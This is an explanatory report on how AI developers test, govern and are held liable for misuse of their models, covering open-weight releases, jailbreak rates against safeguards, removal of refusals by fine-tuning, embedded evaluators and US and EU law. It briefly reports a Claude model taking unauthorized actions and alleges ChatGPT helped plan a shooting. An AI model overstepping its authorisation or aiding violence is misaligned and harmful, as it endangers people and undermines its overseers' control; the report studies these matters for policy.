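A determined attacker could get enough computing power, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

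An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This is less worrying when the material is easy to find, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it, but it matters more if the model can explain a paper the attacker would not have understood.

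The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so it does not show that filtering would work for a large model that can reason and browse for hours. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

Filtering the training data seems unlikely to work well for hacking either, because hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to later training. Even so, the score on ExploitBench, the test of writing attacks on Chrome's code, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai acknowledges in its model card that this ability developed faster than it expected. A developer that had filtered the base model's training data and then stopped testing for hacking ability would have missed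 the change.

### Misuse testing of open-weight models in 2026

Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 came from Chinese companies, whose reporting has changed. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June without publishing any results for hacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI is part of NIST, which now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

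In August, Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at hacking and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the testing. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

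Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But people who download the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing. The model card gives detailed hacking scores but no results for safeguards, biological weapons or a version with its refusals removed.

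Outside evaluators have filled some of the gaps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved writing attacks and stated no such purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were but not whether they were correct, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

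CAISI warned that its safeguard results were a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had not tested a version with the refusals removed. Testing one would probably have changed the hacking results little, since the model already complied with those requests. In biology, the results could greatly understate the potential for misuse, as the zero score for gpt-oss shows.

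The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before the planned release deadline. That gives a developer very little time to act on bad results, though it is better than getting them after release.

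The harshest assessment of GLM-5.3 came from Anthropic, a competitor. In the company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but government bodies have supported the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

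### The case for publishing weights

Public weights make outside research much easier. CAISI could download Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other researchers could attack them and study how they differ from ordinary ones. A developer that hosts its model can offer similar access, but it chooses which researchers get it.

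Companies that sell hosted models also face pressure from open-weight models, which *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes as cheaper competition that customers can adapt and run themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is wary of Chinese models, but finds that American businesses are adopting them for their low cost, flexibility and performance close to that of the leading models.

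Businesses that run a model themselves can also keep their data private. A law firm, for example, can use one without sending its clients' documents to an AI company that might store them. The firm also keeps the model if the developer or a government later decides to withdraw it. When Anthropic suspended its two newest models in June 2026, every customer lost access at once. Nobody could have done that to a model the customers had downloaded, which makes open models dependable but also means the developer cannot recall a dangerous one.

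Defenders also benefit from public weights, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital outside the United States could not get Mythos 5.1 in September, but it could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own software. But attackers get the model on the same day. Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, which doesn't require the developer to keep the weights private forever.

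A new open-weight model may add very little risk if people can already download one that is nearly as good. This argument is close to decisive when the misuse is writing scam messages.

### When small steps add up

The argument from small marginal risk is much weaker for a series of releases, because the small increases can add up. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem with their own method and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

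Z.ai's ExploitBench figures for three open-weight models released in the summer of 2026 show how quickly this can happen:

| Model | Announced | Score | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24.4% | |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32.2% | 7.8 points |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | 22.2 points |

Moonshot could have described a gain of 7.8 points as modest. Z.ai could then have used Kimi K3 as its baseline and counted only 22.2 points, although open-weight models had gained 30 points in about two months. The scores measure progress towards a working attack, so they don't translate directly into harm, but comparing each release only with the previous one would understate the total increase in any measure of risk.

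Public weights also make the baseline hard to lower, because nobody can withdraw them. A developer should therefore be cautious about citing a rival's hosted model to argue that its own open release adds little risk. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in hacking, down from six to ten months. Even if hosted models already have the same abilities, publishing a model's weights gives attackers a version that nobody monitors.

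A developer can avoid the problem by setting a fixed limit and keeping the weights private if an altered version of the model exceeds it, whatever other companies have released. OpenAI used its High threshold this way for gpt-oss. One objection is that once a company has published a model above the limit, a second company that withholds a similar one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of the benefits. This is a reasonable defence for the second company, but it puts most of the responsibility on whichever company would be the first to publish a model with a particular dangerous ability.

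In 2026 that company was often Chinese, so its decision depended partly on Beijing. Webster notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both openness in AI and control over it, and argues that China's government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

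## Who decides that a model is safe enough to release, and who checks?

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, managers decide whether to release a model, following rules that their company wrote and can change. Outside evaluators see far more of this process than they did in 2025, but they can only criticise a decision. The US government is the only outsider that has made one of these companies withdraw a model.

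### From a test result to a decision

A safety framework is the document in which a company sets out its capability thresholds, the safeguards that each one requires, and who approves a release. Suppose a framework has a threshold for models that could help a novice make a known virus, and tests in March suggest that the company's new model has reached it. The company builds classifiers and hires a red team, hoping the classifiers will hold out for 200 hours. In May the testers get through in 20. Whoever approves releases then has four options:

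- *Release with a wider block.* Anthropic did this with Fable 5 when it blocked almost all biology.
- *Limited release.* The company offers the model only to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.
- *Delay.* The company holds the model back until the classifiers improve.
- *Release anyway.* The company decides that 20 hours is enough.

Companies rarely specify in advance how good safeguards must be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a "strong argument" that users will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that two developers could have very different ideas of what counts as a good assessment.

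METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied on numerical benchmarks much more than most companies. But a benchmark helps only if the company has to act on the result. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

### Who can overrule whom

| | Who makes the case | Who decides | Who stands above them |
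|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which usually learn of the decision afterwards |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice | A committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a safety case | A Launch Review forum | Unclear |

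Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approve the report and any release plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. A trust appoints some of the company's directors.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk. This is the best rule in the three frameworks, because a developer can easily excuse releasing a dangerous model by saying that its rivals already sell something similar.

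Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, and to maintain red-teaming, bug bounties and checks on exempt users. If a model reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, the company would apply protections at least that strong to more kinds of request. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded groups would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but it does not promise to meet that standard if others don't.

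Until February 2026, the company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful lose their ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable for training new models but weaker for public release, since a company can delay a launch and still use the model for research. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause, and complained of a "moving goalpost".

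Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead, and when all its close rivals have strong protections. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would trigger neither. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for hacking, although Anthropic sorts its models into two hacking tiers elsewhere. For most kinds of misuse, a delay therefore depends on the judgement of two people.

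At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, estimates the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether to release the model. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra is Critical for hacking, so it needs them at both stages.

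The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the group. This would make the group's advice binding, but the group still wouldn't be independent, because its members are OpenAI leaders. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal obligations, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

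Google DeepMind requires a safety case for a model that reaches one of its critical levels. According to ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the case before general release. Google (2026) says that its Launch Review forum approves model releases and that a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements the forum. The institute's reviewers could not tell whether anyone at the company can stop a release without the executives' agreement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, calls the framework's new governance section thin.

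### The company that gains from release runs the tests

A developer earns money by releasing a model and may lose customers by delaying it. The same developer usually designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. This conflict of interest can lead even honest staff to conclude that the model is safe enough.

Suppose a careful estimate would put a model's risk at 1.5 times the company's limit. The estimate depends on five judgement calls, such as how skilled the attackers are and how long they would keep trying. If staff lean slightly towards release on each one, lowering the estimate by 10% each time, it falls to 0.89 times the limit. The model passes, although nobody has lied and no single choice looks unreasonable.

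Developers also have a reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would ruin the company responsible. But a company can miss its own mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. Its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months for contractors, who had 133 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic then downgraded a verdict it had published in February, which suggests that its earlier checks had missed the problem. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, but outsiders had to rely on the company to find it.

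Time pressure makes the conflict worse. Outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). If they find a serious problem in the last week, the company has to cancel a planned launch and may have no time to build a better safeguard.

Government institutes work to tight schedules too. Their results on Kimi K3 came four days before the planned release, and the UK institute's findings on Fable 5 were still interim when the model launched.

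Some developers have waited, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Anthropic has also paused work for reasons other than misuse. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports one such case from the summer.

### Anthropic's pause in releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. It applies to new models, so Fable 5.2, released earlier that month, stayed on sale.

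The same essay announced a separate delay in training, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Johnson's article treats the two delays as one, but the six weeks apply to the training delay. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length.

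In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Amodei also hopes that visible caution will push other companies to match it, since recruits and customers notice which developers are careful. Anthropic's policy allowed for a pause but left the decision to the company.

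Critics of the essay mostly object to its wider argument about the pace of AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but says it does not go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

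Pausing releases does little to answer Lifland, because Anthropic can keep developing models that it does not sell. It does much more to prevent misuse, since the public cannot misuse a model it has no access to. However, honest users also have to wait, and the protection weakens once a rival releases a similar model with worse safeguards. Outsiders can judge the pause properly only if Anthropic publishes the standard its classifiers failed to meet and the test results that lead it to end the pause.

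### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, pledged to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since let in several groups on different terms:

| | What they can see | What they can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
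| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal systems, using company equipment | Their own risk assessments | Sensitive details, but not a whole report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | Reports, including the conditions and limits of their work | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | An independent assessment of those tests | The same as for Apollo |

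None of these evaluators can block a release. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss. This disclosure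 is much better than silent cuts, but readers still have to trust METR's reasoning on the points they would most like to check.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

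Gyges is right about authority, but the evidence on independence is more favourable to METR. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially.

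METR and the interpretability company Goodfire also signed agreements with OpenAI, for a total of four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access", which give assessors less access than an employee would normally have.

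These arrangements have a larger gap for misuse. Apollo is looking for signs that models undermine OpenAI's control over them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concerns tests for behaviour such as deception. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three areas: how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents may do, and whether models are aligned. All three mainly concern what a model might do on its own, so none would show whether a company was right to accept a classifier that lasted 20 hours.

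Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio is the more obvious check on decisions about weapons, but Anthropic gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish. It would make sense to give a biology evaluator METR's terms, with a right to see the red team's full results before launch.

Deeper access carries some risk, because an evaluator who can see a company's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models.

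### What governments can see and stop

Government institutes have been testing some models before release since 2024. The American and British institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI (2024), tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking and software development, and checked how strong its safeguards were. They published the full report on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. Anthropic could learn from such tests before release, but its customers could not. The institutes are more independent than the developer because they have no sales to protect, but they needed its cooperation to test the model early.

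In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to issue an order that led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models, and OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

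Thirty days would be useful, since the UK institute made progress against Fable 5's safeguards within days. But the public knows little about what the government tests or what result would lead it to object. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The government is the only outsider that has stopped a release, yet it explains its decisions less than the other outsiders do. Keeping attack methods secret is sensible, but the government could do that and still publish its standards.

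On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An evaluator usually tests the model, while an auditor checks whether the company followed its own rules. Anthropic's policy already provides for an audit about once a year, but that audit covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

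*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the agreement, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If that is enough, a company could keep its promise even if outsiders mostly examined alignment and did not review its decisions on misuse. Some US states are making audits compulsory, which would give auditors a more secure position than an agreement that companies can leave.

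### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies from sources including public documents, news reports and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

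Risk assessment is the area closest to testing for misuse. It covers tests of dangerous abilities, the methods testers used to draw out the model's best performance, uplift trials, independent review of the results, outside testing before release, and bug bounties.

| | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
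| xAI | D− | F |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

OpenAI ranked first on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and had more varied outside testing, but its lead was too small to change its letter grade. The gap between the top three and the bottom five is large enough to take seriously.

The grades measure what companies disclose as much as what they do, because the institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are true. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. An F could mean that a company ran no tests or that it published none. The experts also chose for themselves how much weight to give each item.

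The overall grade is a poor guide to how well a company prevents misuse because it also covers areas such as whistleblower protection and plans for superintelligence. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the grades predate the summer's disputes over jailbreaks, the arrival of embedded evaluators and the release pause. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular model would learn more from its system card and any outside test of its safeguards, because the grades cover a company's general practice.

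## What do laws and courts require of developers?

Binding laws now cover the largest developers, but most of these laws require a company to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Only the European Union comes close to forbidding the release of a model that does badly in testing. Courts could demand more, because a victim can argue that a developer was careless even if it broke no statute. American judges have not yet settled whether a developer must pay when a user deliberately uses its model to harm someone else.

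### Four laws on the most capable models

The EU AI Act applies to models that developers offer in the EU, wherever the company is based. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As of December 2026, the European and Californian laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The details of the state laws below come from a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

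| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above that level | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
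| Start date | August 2025, with enforcement a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | Two days for some incidents, under the code of practice | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

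The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. OpenAI takes in about $2 billion a month, according to a *Complaint* (2026) that a shooting victim's widow filed against it. At that rate it takes in $1 million in about 22 minutes, whereas 3% of a year's revenue would be $720 million. A state attorney general's investigation might worry a company more than the fine, since customers and investors would hear about it.

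### What Europe requires before release

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to reduce the risks they find. A separate Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. Developers can follow the code or show that they comply with the Act in another way.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes what a company promises when it signs. Before release, it must:

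- write a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, and say which are acceptable;
- test the model with suitable methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much it helps people;
- leave a safety margin in case the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability or attackers get around the safeguards;
- go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable;
- send a report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules.

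The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for testing in good faith and publishing the results.

These duties are much stronger than the American ones, because a signatory promises to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. But the company defines "acceptable" itself. If it decides that a biology classifier only needs to hold out for 20 hours, the AI Office has to show that this is too little. From 2 August 2026, according to the overview, the European Commission can demand information, inspect models and order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

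The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Like the companies' own policies, it has no specific test for ordinary fraud or harassment.

### What the state laws leave out

The three state laws require a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it looks for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside testers. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does not require any particular test or specify a result that would block a release. A developer could probably comply by publishing a vague framework and following it.

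The Illinois law turns voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer will have to obey its own framework from 2028, and may not mislead the public about whether it does. If it weakens the framework in an important way, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An auditor with access to unredacted documents will check all this every year, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the audit concerns compliance, so an auditor could approve a developer that carefully followed a poor framework.

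Smaller companies have much lighter duties. A developer with $400 million in revenue that trains an equally powerful model must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but need not publish a risk assessment. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford expensive tests, but it is a bad measure of danger, especially if the company publishes the model's weights.

The biggest gap is in the definition of "catastrophic risk". It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped its developer's or user's control. Three invented cases show the effect:

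- A model helps a chemist make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. The definition covers this.
- A gang directs a model, step by step, through an attack on a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The definition probably excludes this because people supervised the attack. If the gang had given the model a target and walked away, the definition would probably cover it.
- A man uses a chatbot to plan a shooting that kills two people. The definition excludes this.

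MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* lists cyberattacks among the harms that all three laws address, but the Illinois law covers fewer cyberattacks than that suggests. It treats a supervised attack more leniently than an unsupervised one with the same victims, which is odd for a law about dangerous models.

One exception in the definition is better designed. It excludes information only if the public can already get it in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't argue that its model adds no risk because a rival's model gives the same instructions. Otherwise, each release could look harmless compared with the last.

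MultiState notes that only state attorneys general can enforce these laws. Someone hurt by a user's crime cannot sue under them and must rely on older law, mainly negligence and product liability. California's legislators seem to have expected companies to do more than file reports. They wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the risks they can foresee. What counts as due care is the central question in a negligence case.

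### How negligence works

Suppose a hotel knows that the lock on a guest's door is broken and does nothing. A burglar walks in and attacks the guest, who sues the hotel. The guest has to prove four things:

- *Duty.* The hotel had a legal obligation to take care of its guests' safety.
- *Breach.* A reasonable hotel would have mended the lock.
- *Causation.* A working lock would probably have prevented the attack, and the attack was the kind of harm that made the broken lock dangerous.
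- *Damage.* The guest suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A burglar's crime against a guest does not automatically excuse a hotel with poor security, but the hotel has a relationship with its guests. American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, and most victims of AI misuse are strangers to the developer.

The law generally doesn't require people to protect others from a third party, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to take steps to protect that person. People whose own actions increase a danger can also owe a duty to those it threatens. Both exceptions matter for AI developers because victims can accuse a company of seeing the danger and telling nobody, or of providing a product that helped the attacker. The company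 could have no duty to call the police but still have a duty not to help the attacker.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Judges and lawyers often explain breach with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it would have been expected to prevent:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*.

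Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P*₀ is the chance of harm without it, *P*₁ is the chance with it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a better classifier. Without it, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will use the model to cause $5 billion of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. The classifier would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by $2.5 million. Because that is more than the classifier costs, leaving it out looks careless.

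The answer depends heavily on the estimates. If the classifier also prevents honest users from doing work worth $1 million, its full cost is $3 million and the developer can reasonably omit it. If the original chance was 1 in 10,000, the classifier saves only $250,000. If it was 1 in 100, the classifier saves $25 million and omitting it would be unreasonable.

For severe misuse, experts could easily disagree by that much, because the worst attacks have never happened and there is no frequency to measure. The size of the loss depends on how many people would die and what value a court puts on their lives. It is also hard to tell how much a precaution helps. The testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards got very different results depending on their skills and the rules they worked under. Even the results of the large laboratory trial of novices were consistent with access to models either lowering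 the chance of success or doubling it.

Juries therefore seldom do this calculation. They usually hear what a reasonable company would have done, what other companies do, and what the defendant knew. A developer's own tests are likely to be the best evidence of what it knew. If a red team broke the safeguards in an afternoon and the company released the product anyway, a victim's lawyer would have strong evidence of negligence without the calculation.

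### Defects in design and warning

Victims can also bring product liability claims. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove the company was careless, only that its product was defective and the defect caused the harm. A product can be defective because the factory made it badly, because its design is unsafe, or because it lacks a necessary warning. Disputes over AI misuse are mostly about design.

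American courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which usually involves comparing it with a safer alternative. The second test resembles the cost-benefit test for negligence, except that courts apply it to the product and not to the company's behaviour.

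A maker is not usually liable for a use that nobody could have foreseen. A developer that has published a threat profile describing the misuse would struggle to use that defence. The defence is stronger if the attacker used an ability that nobody had thought to test.

Warnings do little to prevent misuse. A label saying "do not use this chatbot to plan a crime" will not stop someone who intends to murder, and the victim never sees it. Warnings are more useful when the developer gives them to a deployer, which can add its own safeguards.

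It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become seriously ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court decided that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law. A developer can argue that the same is true of its model's answers. A victim can reply that the defect lies in the software around the answers, such as a filter that failed or an alert that reached no one.

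The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It does not reduce a company's liability when someone else's actions contributed to the damage. A victim of misuse would still have to prove that the software was defective.

### The Florida State University lawsuits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and seriously wounded five others at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the two killed, sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026. She also sued Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, who had pleaded not guilty to murder, according to PBS.

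The complaint alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months, and that the chatbot identified guns from photographs, explained that a Glock pistol has no safety catch and, shortly before the attack, described how to load a shotgun. The chatbot also allegedly discussed how many victims would bring national attention (News4JAX, 2026). Prosecutors say it also advised on the place and time with the most potential victims (Fortune, 2026).

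The claims against OpenAI include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and "negligent entrustment", which means letting someone have a dangerous thing when you should know they are unfit to use it. Several concern testing. Joshi says OpenAI did too little safety testing before and after release. The alternatives in the complaint include better red-teaming, independent audits with enough time to test, and pausing a release when testers find a risk. Joshi also asks for systems that detect danger across many conversations and refer it to a human reviewer.

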